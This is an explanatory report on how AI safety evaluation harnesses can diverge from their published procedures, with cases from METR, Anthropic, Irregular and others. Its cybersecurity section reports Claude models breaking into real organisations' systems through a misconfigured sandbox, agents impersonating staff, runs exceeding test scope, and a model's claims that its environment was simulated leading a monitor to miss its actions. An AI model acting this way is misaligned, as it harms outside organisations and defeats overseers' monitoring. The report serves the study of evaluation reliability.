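# Checking that AI safety evaluations run the procedure their reports describe

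## How an evaluation harness produces a score, and where it can depart from the report

An evaluation harness is software that sends test items to an AI model, records the model's outputs and computes a score from them. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers use harnesses to measure, among other things, how often a model helps with harmful requests and how good it is at potentially dangerous work such as breaking into computers. They publish the scores in papers and in system cards (technical documents that companies release alongside a new model). The reported procedure is their written description of how they ran the test. The executed procedure is what the code, settings and computing environment did in the run that produced the published score. Most readers see only the description and have to trust that the run matched it.

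Whether an evaluation ran as reported matters because its results guide decisions about the model. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards accompany it and what the next round of safety training should address. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a particular set of tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, the US standards agency NIST judged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

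### One test item on its way to a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, wrote the whole process as one nested formula:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, which contains the test items and any correct answers. P is the prompt specification, which turns each item into the text the model receives. I is inference, in which the model m generates its output under particular settings. E is extraction and scoring, which finds the answer in the output and marks it. A is aggregation, which combines the item marks into the final score S. Besides the dataset, an evaluator sets nine fields: the prompt template and chat formatting under P; decoding, maximum output length and stop sequences under I; the extraction rule, scoring rule and denominator policy under E; and the aggregation rule under A.

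Suppose the item is a request for help with a cybercrime, taken from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The harness first inserts the request into a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for the item. The template may add instructions, worked examples or a required answer format. Chat formatting then adds the markers that show the model where the user's turn begins and ends.

The model then generates a reply. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random. Its temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, its top-k setting limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and its top-p setting limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A model that refuses a request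 under greedy decoding might comply in some sampled runs. The length limit and the stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as it appears, determine how much of the reply the harness receives. If the stop sequence is a line break and the model begins by writing out its reasoning, generation can end before the model gives an answer. This is why one model in the tests by Berriche and colleagues returned empty outputs.

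The extractor is the code that picks the model's answer out of its text. In a multiple-choice test, it might search for the last capital letter from A to D. It usually has less to do when the prompt is a harmful request, although the harness may still have to remove the model's reasoning before scoring the reply.

The scorer then marks the answer right or wrong, safe or harmful. Some scorers search the reply for listed phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several media, counts a reply as the model's own refusal if its first 20 characters contain one of twelve phrases such as "sorry" or "i cannot". *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) calculates its refusal rate with a looser rule that accepts a listed phrase anywhere in the reply. Either rule would record a refusal when a model apologises and then gives the instructions.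 Other scorers are language models acting as judges, which can take the whole reply into account. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, used a Claude model as judge and classed a disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance. The judge refused to assess 34 of 800 replies because of its own safety training or filters, and the researchers labelled those by hand.

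Aggregating marks into a score also involves choices. HELM Safety, a public suite that includes HarmBench, gives each item the average of two judges' marks on a five-point rubric. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) instead converts the marks to pass or fail, passing an item only when both judges gave it full marks, and reports a HarmBench pass rate of 67%. A more lenient cut-off on the same marks would have produced the same pass rate or a higher one.

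Tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, have more parts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness from the agent harness, or scaffold, which is the software that lets a model call tools and act on the results. The score describes the model and scaffold together. It may also depend on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds three times in four, its chance of succeeding in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding in at least one of them is about 98%. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, adds two factors, the agent's reliability and the configuration of the sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which the agent works. A sandbox can differ from what the model's instructions describe. In the four incidents in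 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet.

Since E and A come after generation, an evaluator who has kept the raw outputs can change the scorer or the denominator policy and recompute the score without running the model again. This is called re-scoring, and it isolates the effect of the change exactly. A new template or decoding rule changes the outputs, so the evaluator has to generate new ones.

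### Divergences, unspecified fields and faithful faults

A score can mislead even when every statement in the report is true, so it helps to identify exactly what went wrong in a given case.

A divergence is a point on which the executed procedure contradicts the reported one. For example, the paper on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, reports sampling with temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50. The released script sets none of these and, as Berriche and colleagues found, effectively decodes greedily. This is strong evidence of a divergence but not quite proof, because CyberMetric's developers may have used settings other than the script's to produce the published scores.

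An unspecified field is a setting that affects the score but that the evaluators left out of the report. For example, Berriche and colleagues audited eight benchmarks and found that the documentation for all eight left stop sequences undefined. Across all nine fields they audited, 36 of the 72 entries were undefined and 8 were contradicted. Leaving a field out doesn't make the report false, but anyone who rebuilds the test has to choose a value, and two careful people can choose differently and get different scores.

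A faithful fault is a flaw in the procedure itself, which the code carries out as reported. A likely example comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that its grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". If the written procedure called for a match with the stored value, the code followed the procedure and the rule was bad. If the written procedure had instead allowed for rounding, the same line of code would be a divergence. Comparing the text with the code can expose a divergence but not a faithful fault, because in a faithful fault the two agree.

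### An invented example with 100 harmful requests

The denominator policy is the rule for whether unreadable or missing answers count in the total. The following numbers are invented. An evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests; the model refuses 60, complies with 20 and returns 20 empty outputs. The harmful-compliance rate can come out at any of these values:

| Treatment of the 20 empty outputs | Calculation | Harmful-compliance rate |
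|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, as neither refusal nor compliance | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Drop them from the total | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Count everything that is not a refusal as compliance | (20 + 20) / 100 | 40% |

All of these treatments are plausible. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), repetitive or uncertain replies stay in the denominator but count as neither refusal nor harmful compliance, which gives the 20% here. As released, one task in CTI-Bench, a test of knowledge about cyber threats, drops invalid answers, which can badly distort the score. Berriche and colleagues calculated that one model, which gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, scored 100.0% on valid answers and 0.2% on the total. The 40% can arise when a scorer detects refusals with a list of phrases. An empty output contains no refusal phrase, so the scorer does not record a refusal, and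 an evaluator who then subtracts the refusal rate from 100% counts the 20 blank outputs as harmful assistance.

Suppose the report defines the rate as the "share of responses that complied". A rate of 40% doesn't fit this definition, because it counts empty outputs as compliance, and an empty output gives no one any help. The rate is 20% if an empty output is a response and 25% if it is not, and the definition doesn't settle which. So if the code computed 40%, the report contains a divergence. If it computed 20% or 25%, the published number is compatible with the text, and the denominator policy is an unspecified field. *UniSAFE* defines its non-harmful rate as a "share of prompts", and with that wording only 20% would fit. If the report had said that every output without a refusal phrase counts as compliance, 40% would match the report and the error would be a faithful fault.

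A difference of five percentage points can reverse a comparison between two models. If the invented case also included an older model that responded to all 100 requests, refusing 77 and complying with 23, its rate would be 23% under all three policies. The new model would appear safer than the old one at 20% and more dangerous at 25%, even though neither model's outputs had changed.

### Elicitation, contamination and the direction of an error

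Elicitation, which matters mostly for tests of capability, is the prompting, tools, retries and other help that evaluators give a model to bring out its full ability. A test of dangerous capability is supposed to show what a determined user could get out of the model, and a model with poor tools or a single attempt may fall well short of that. In the CORE-Bench case, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed grading and task errors and gave the agent a less constrained scaffold. The rise combines the effects of all these changes, so it is unclear how much came from elicitation.

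*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies elicit too little, so they underestimate what their models can do, and that they disclose too little for outsiders to tell by how much. The lack of disclosure is the more serious problem here. As a partial remedy for weak elicitation, *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting the threshold that triggers precautions below the level of real danger. But a company can only size this buffer if it knows what elicitation took place. If the plan was ten attempts with tools and the harness ran one attempt without them, the buffer is too small and nothing in the report would reveal it.

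A contamination filter is a step meant to keep test items out of the training data, or to drop leaked items from the test. Without one, a model may do well because it has seen the answer. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after an improved filter caught unintended solutions that the first version had missed. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three such solutions wrong without re-running them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaks and re-ran the eleven affected problems. Eight were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both corrections were tiny, but marking all eleven wrong, as in the single-agent case, would have lowered the multi-agent score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

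Statements about training data can be wrong too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported that the only data the company had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, was the public training set. The company then corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test set. The divergence apparently had little effect on the corrected results, since those came from a semi-private set that the company had not trained on.

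When an evaluation measures a dangerous capability, the more serious error is a score that is too low, because it can lead a company to release the model without safeguards it needs. For refusals, the more serious error is a score that is too high. Leaked test items can make a model look more capable of harm than it is or, if the model has learned the approved replies to known test questions, safer than it is.

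Overestimating danger also does harm. It can delay a useful model or burden it with restrictions, and it draws safety researchers towards a problem the model does not have. The 20 blanks that were counted as harmful replies might prompt a round of training towards more refusal, when the fault was a stop sequence. Too much refusal is also a failure, and *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for applicants to a research grant programme, asks evaluators to measure both harm and over-refusal.

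### A correct run of the wrong test

All of this is separate from whether a test measures the right thing, which researchers call construct validity. Berriche and colleagues explicitly separate the two. They study whether the measurement is reliable, and note that a benchmark can be reproducible and internally consistent and still fail to capture the real-world ability it is said to represent. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks two questions about safety evaluations that biologists ask about laboratory papers: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? In one example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The measurement could be accurate and the claim still wrong, since the cells might be breaking the protein down faster.

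The first of those questions depends on an accurate account of the run. A critic might argue that 100 blunt requests poorly represent what a skilled attacker would try. That argument is about validity, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how the code handled empty outputs. But the critic also needs to know whether the model refused those requests or returned nothing.

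## Scoring and statistical errors that evaluators found in their own work

A harness can run every test item correctly and still make an error when it combines the results into one number. A well-documented case comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. Until March 2026, its code fitted a slightly different statistical model from the one METR described, which inflated the headline figures for the strongest AI models.

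### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled human needs to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and two seconds for GPT-2, a much older model.

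The figures discussed here come from a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Human professionals are timed on most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human measurement and use an expert's value instead. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail.

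To get from these results to a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, t is the length of the task and p is the predicted chance that the model completes it. The fit estimates two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

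The reported procedure finds h and β by maximum likelihood, meaning that it chooses the values under which the observed passes and failures would have been most probable. It does this by maximising

L = Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

The sum runs over the tasks, and S is the share of attempts that the model passed. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, which keeps a large family of similar tasks from dominating the result.

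The same two numbers also give the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends heavily on the slope. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that this is a weakness. A curve with two parameters cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. A more flexible curve would have been better, but there were too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and METR wanted a method that was easy to understand.

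### The penalty in the code

The code that ran until 3 March 2026 maximised a different quantity:

C × L − Σβ², with C = 10

METR fits each model separately, so the second term is the square of that model's slope. This is a regularization penalty, which statisticians often add to stop a fit from following noise in a small sample. C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty. The correction raised C from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data and left it with no practical effect. METR kept the term because that was simpler than rewriting the code.

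A penalty on the slope also affects h, even though h isn't in the penalty, because the two parameters trade off against each other.

The fit now penalizes steep curves, so it gives a smaller β than the data alone would support. But h is not penalized. At the best value of h, a small change in h no longer improves the fit, which, from the formula for L, means that Σ w(S − p) = 0. The weighted averages of predicted and observed success must therefore be equal, with or without the penalty. A flatter curve can only keep the same average by predicting less success on short tasks and more on long ones, so in effect the curve pivots around a point somewhere in the middle of the data.

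A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve is still above 50% at this turning point and crosses 50% among the longer tasks. The flattening has raised the curve there, which moves the crossing to an even longer task and increases the model's horizon. A weak model's curve is already below 50% at the turning point, so it crosses 50% among the shorter tasks, where the flattening has lowered the curve and shortened the horizon.

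In a hypothetical example of the effect, one model succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks and another on 30%. The slope of each curve then falls by a tenth, while its success rate at one hour stays the same.

| Invented model | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (70% at one hour) | 1.0 | 2 h 20 min | 35 min |
| Strong (70% at one hour) | 0.9 | 2 h 34 min | 33 min |
| Weak (30% at one hour) | 1.0 | 25.7 min | 6.4 min |
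| Weak (30% at one hour) | 0.9 | 23.4 min | 5.0 min |

The strong model's 50% horizon rises by 10% and its 80% horizon falls by 6%. The weak model's 50% horizon falls by 9% and its 80% horizon by 22%. METR found the same pattern in its real results. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and had less effect on those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons for all models, especially the earlier ones.

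### How much the error mattered

Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the old values were up to 25% too high. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that lists the current figures, had included Claude Opus 4.6 for eleven days when the correction came. The model's corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. If the correction reduced it by the full 20%, the earlier figure was about 15 hours.

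This error is small for the long-run trend. There are more than 14 doublings between GPT-2's two-second horizon and Opus 4.6's twelve-hour one, and an excess of 25% is about a third of one doubling. At the 2025 paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days, that is roughly two months of progress. The error matters more for judging whether a particular model has crossed a specific threshold. For strong models, the 50% horizon overstated what they could do, while the 80% horizon tended to understate what they could do reliably. Understating is the more dangerous mistake if a company bases its precautions on the figure.

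The published uncertainty was far larger than the error. Two days after the fix, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, also noted that the dataset had only 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. But a wide interval does not protect against this kind of mistake. METR builds its intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. If the fitting code contains an unintended penalty, every fit contains it, and the whole interval shifts.

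The usual test of a statistical model would not have exposed the error either. In a later analysis, METR fitted several alternative curves while leaving out one task family at a time, then checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. The original penalised version and the corrected one did about equally well. A third version, which forced all the AI models to share a single slope, did best. Predictions improved the more strongly slopes were pulled towards their common average, but METR saw no good reason to pull them towards zero, as the accidental penalty had done. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed the advantage of a shared slope on METR's public data, where it beat METR's own specification on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy.

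The penalty was a divergence from the maximum-likelihood procedure that METR describes. The 2025 paper is less clear-cut. Its main formula is the same logistic curve with no penalty, but Kwa and colleagues also listed regularization among the settings that made little difference to their trend, so a careful reader could have known that the analysis used it somewhere. If "logistic regression" in that paper leaves the fitting method open, the penalty's strength was closer to a detail the main text left unspecified than to a divergence.

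METR's changelog entry for 3 March 2026 is a single line about correcting "a regularization mistake". Its later analysis gives the formula and the effects, but in neither place did METR explain who noticed the mistake or what prompted them to look. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so an outsider could have found the penalty by comparing the fitting function with the formula. METR says that in its routine checks, staff and language models flag runs in which a model may have gamed the scoring, and reviewers decide whether to re-score them before the results go into the analysis pipeline. The penalty was applied only after the scores were final, so these checks would not have caught it, and METR could correct it without new model runs.

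### A larger distortion in the reported procedure

The corrected code still has a problem with slopes, but this one comes from the described procedure, which the code follows. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. In maximum likelihood fitting, if the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success, a failure adds about 6,900 times as much to the loss as a success does. Flattening the curve reduces this loss but, like the penalty, raises the 50% horizon for the strongest models and lowers the 80% horizon.

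METR tested this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 25% drop in the 50% horizon is larger than the regularization mistake caused for any model, and it occurred even though the code now follows the procedure as described.

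Other defensible choices move the results by similar amounts or more. These are METR's own estimates:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty (the correction) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; generally within 5–10% for others |
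| Cap human task times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for noise in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, with 0% to 60% possible |

The private-task result shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did very well on these, and without the public tasks its horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in a small set of tasks rather than leaked answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones.

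Most of these changes lower the estimates, but one possible refinement raises them. METR's task lengths use only successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the tasks then count as harder. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The growth rate therefore looks fairly solid, but any single model's horizon is a rough figure and would remain so even if the code were fixed.

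### Where METR's measure stands now

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the old suite's tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the original series of updates ended with that model.

Nguyen and Fithian also examined METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve shared by all the models and found that difficulty barely changes among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly as METR assumed. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The code again implements the method correctly, and the weakness is in the assumption about difficulty.

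METR still evaluates public models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. It concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, and included diagnostics for the time horizons.

### The bias score of zero

An older case from Anthropic involved much simpler arithmetic. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes about protected groups, across nine social dimensions. Its bias score runs from −1 (strong bias against the stereotype) through 0 (no bias) to 1 (strong stereotypical bias).

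Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes why the company wrote its own implementation of BBQ. The company had first tried BIG-bench, a collection of 204 evaluations by more than 450 contributors, which included a variant called BBQ-lite. Anyone could submit an evaluation, with limited vetting. While setting up BIG-bench, Anthropic's staff found bugs in several of the evaluations, notably in the code for BBQ-lite. They could find no working open-source version of BBQ to start from, so one of the company's best engineers spent an uninterrupted week implementing it.

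Some of Anthropic's models then scored 0. Staff took this as a sign of progress and shared the results inside the company. One of BBQ's main developers, who worked there, asked whether anyone had run a simple control to see if the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not.

The score could not reveal this because it measures the balance between two kinds of answer. In a simplified version, the score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions. A model that gives 40 of each on 100 questions scores 0, and so does a model that returns nothing on all 100. The share of questions answered distinguishes the two models, since it is 80% for the first and 0% for the second.

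If the scorer worked as BBQ defines it, this was a faithful fault. Anthropic called the results "technically unbiased", which suggests that the arithmetic was right and the interpretation was wrong. But this classification is uncertain because Anthropic did not explain why the models failed to answer. The models may have declined the questions, the prompt may have been badly formatted, or the extractor may have missed their answers. In the last two cases, the harness would have departed from the intended procedure, and a published report of the score would have contained a divergence. The control caught the problem while the result was still internal.

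The BBQ-lite bug is harder to classify because Anthropic did not describe it. The code most likely diverged from BBQ-lite's written description, since an implementation bug usually means that the code did something its developers had not intended. But the code could also have correctly implemented a flawed design. Anthropic also did not say how much the bug changed any score.

A reviewer reading the code line by line might well have missed the zero, since a correct scorer would have produced it. It came to light when someone who knew how the score behaved when a model gave no answers asked a question. The result was also good news for the company, and people tend to check a result less carefully when they were hoping for it.

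### Which errors become visible

Outsiders can learn much more from some corrections than from others. METR published both formulas, the value of C, and the effect on each model, so a reader can check the mechanism and the size of the error. Anthropic gave the cause of its BrowseComp correction and the old and new scores. The only detail given for BBQ-lite is the word "bugs".

Published corrections are weak evidence of how common such errors are, because an error becomes public only if someone looks for it, recognises it and decides to publish it. Three disclosed errors could be the only three that occurred or three out of several hundred. Correction counts are also a misleading way to compare evaluators, since one that publishes its code and keeps a changelog can have more corrections on record than one that makes more mistakes but checks for them less.

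## Test conditions that were not as stated: network access, elicitation and contamination filters

METR could correct its time horizons without new model runs because it applied the penalty after the models had finished. Recalculating cannot correct results when the test conditions were wrong. If a model had an unintended internet connection or had already seen the questions, its stored outputs come from a different test than the one in the report.

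### Network access in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, the evaluator hides secret text (the flag) on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. In four incidents during such exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had stated in all four prompts that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The incidents comprise seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

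Anthropic wrote the prompts, which said there was no internet access, and an outside company called Irregular built the test environments, which had it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reported that neither had known of it until the week before. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional, but adds that evaluators sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it and an exercise without it is less realistic. An engineer who found an open connection therefore might not have seen it as a fault. It was a fault only because the prompt denied it, and checking for that required someone to compare both companies' work. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each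 test's setup and agreeing it with the customer.

The two accounts don't quite match on how far the fault extended. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which affected several of its customers, but Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have been concentrating on the scenario that its customers had in common. The number of scenarios matters because the same fault in three of them suggests a shared default that nobody had checked, rather than a slip in setting up one.

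The open connection could have raised or lowered the scores, and it is hard to tell which. A model with internet access can look up techniques or download tools that the exercise was meant to withhold, which would make it seem more capable than it is. It can also waste time, as in the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, where the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and turned to a real company with the same name, which brought it no closer to the flag. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so they would barely change an average score. But that rate covers only runs in which a model acted against real systems. It leaves out any in which a model just looked something up online, and those are the most likely to have raised a score.

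The false statement also made the models' behaviour hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because the models had been misled about where they were. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since edited the evidence shown to the models and restarted them from points partway through the transcripts. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but only part of why they acted as they did there.

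### Three searches through the transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cyber evaluations two days later, and it found the first three incidents within a day. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

| Search | Transcripts | Method | Incidents found |
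|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 | An AI agent searched runs that might have had internet access | Three |
| August 2026 | A set that the July search had missed | A scan, after staff came across the set while preparing files for METR | A fourth, from January 2026 |
| Reported in September 2026 | About 481 million | Automatic detection of public internet addresses, then review of 9.2 million transcripts by Claude | The same four, and no others as severe |

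Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The company found the gap almost by chance while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. Without that investigation, the public count might have stayed at three, with the earliest known incident dated to April instead of January.

The July search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. This was a sensible way to narrow the search, but the company was looking for cases where people were wrong about which runs had access. The search could therefore easily leave out a misconfigured run that everyone believed was sealed. It is unclear whether it missed the August set for this reason, since the agent might also have overlooked transcripts that were available to it.

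The third search depended much less on anyone's beliefs. Its first stage looked for traces of a connection, such as public IP addresses, across a deliberately wide range of material that included many evaluations unrelated to hacking. About 2% of the transcripts went on to the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check. A search with an even chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The result therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the search was good or excellent. Anthropic also already knew about the four incidents when it ran the search.

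When a language model reviews the transcripts, the reasoning in them can mislead it. In a separate test, Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its offline monitors, which use a language model to review a run after it has ended. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. This rose to about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. If a prompt misstates the test conditions, the model can therefore repeat the error in its reasoning, and the reviewer can accept it as an excuse.

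Irregular pointed out that most security monitoring tools flag nearly everything in the logs of a hacking exercise, because those logs are full of attacks by design. The incidents also usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run.

Checking before the run would have been much easier. Anthropic listed careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A single attempt to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company has since built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access during a run, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reports that a review of recent internal evaluations found various other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used.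 None of these led to outside systems being compromised, but they show that this type of fault was not confined to one supplier.

### Incidents that do not establish a misconfiguration

A model that reaches a real website during a test may have had permission to be online. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff. The agents did not gain access to private data. The events took place during an alignment evaluation (a test of whether models behave as their developers intend) involving the company Trajectory Labs. To the site's owner, they resemble the Claude incidents, but they would look the same whether the evaluators had opened the connection on purpose or by mistake, so they are not a confirmed second case of the same fault.

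UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, deliberately allowed internet access in a test it ran in July 2026. It still identified 19 actions beyond the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. A model can therefore exceed its instructions even when evaluators have configured the network exactly as they intended. This makes harm to outsiders a poor way to detect configuration errors, and the absence of harm is no evidence that the configuration was right.

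### Anthropic's elicitation shortfall in 2024

If an evaluator gives a model too little help, nobody outside the company is likely to notice, because the lower score looks exactly like a weaker model's. The clearest documented case is known because Anthropic disclosed it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the capabilities that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations under the first version had not used basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from that month, quotes the admission.

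Both of the missing techniques are simple. In chain-of-thought prompting, the evaluator has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In best-of-N, the model makes N attempts and the evaluator keeps the best. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the evaluator can recognise a success, ten attempts raise the chance to 65%. Leaving out such techniques makes a model look less capable. The size of the error is unknown, because Anthropic didn't fully list what was missing or say which evaluations were affected.

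Readers of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3 did have some warning. In passages quoted in the forum post, the company said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. It considered its prompting and scaffolding far from optimal, especially in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and thought its way of removing refusals was worse than training a version of the model without them. The case is therefore more a departure from the company's policy than a false statement to the public. Still, a general warning is much less useful than a list of techniques, because an outsider can't use it to estimate how much capability the tests missed.

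An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied to the post that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken it across them. The post's author agreed about the risk in that round but rejected Anthropic's more general statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. That statement is hard to reconcile with the employee's admission.

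A weak point in the employee's defence is that the distance to the threshold came from the same under-elicited tests. In the example above, if the threshold is a 50% success rate, the model appears to be 40 points below it with one attempt but is 15 points above it with ten. The defence is much stronger if the model failed for reasons that no prompt would fix, which someone would have to establish by examining the failures.

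METR had proposed a procedure for this in March 2024. Its guidelines ask evaluators to give the model, at a minimum, chain-of-thought reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks, and then to work out why each failed run failed. A failure is "spurious" if it doesn't reflect the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it across all kinds of tasks. Examples include code that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions, and refusals on ethical grounds. When a failure is spurious, the evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Failures caused by bad reasoning about a difficult technical concept still count as failures. Evaluators also have some discretion to exclude or repeat runs, but they must not use it to lower the total score, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such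 changes as evidence of gaming. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

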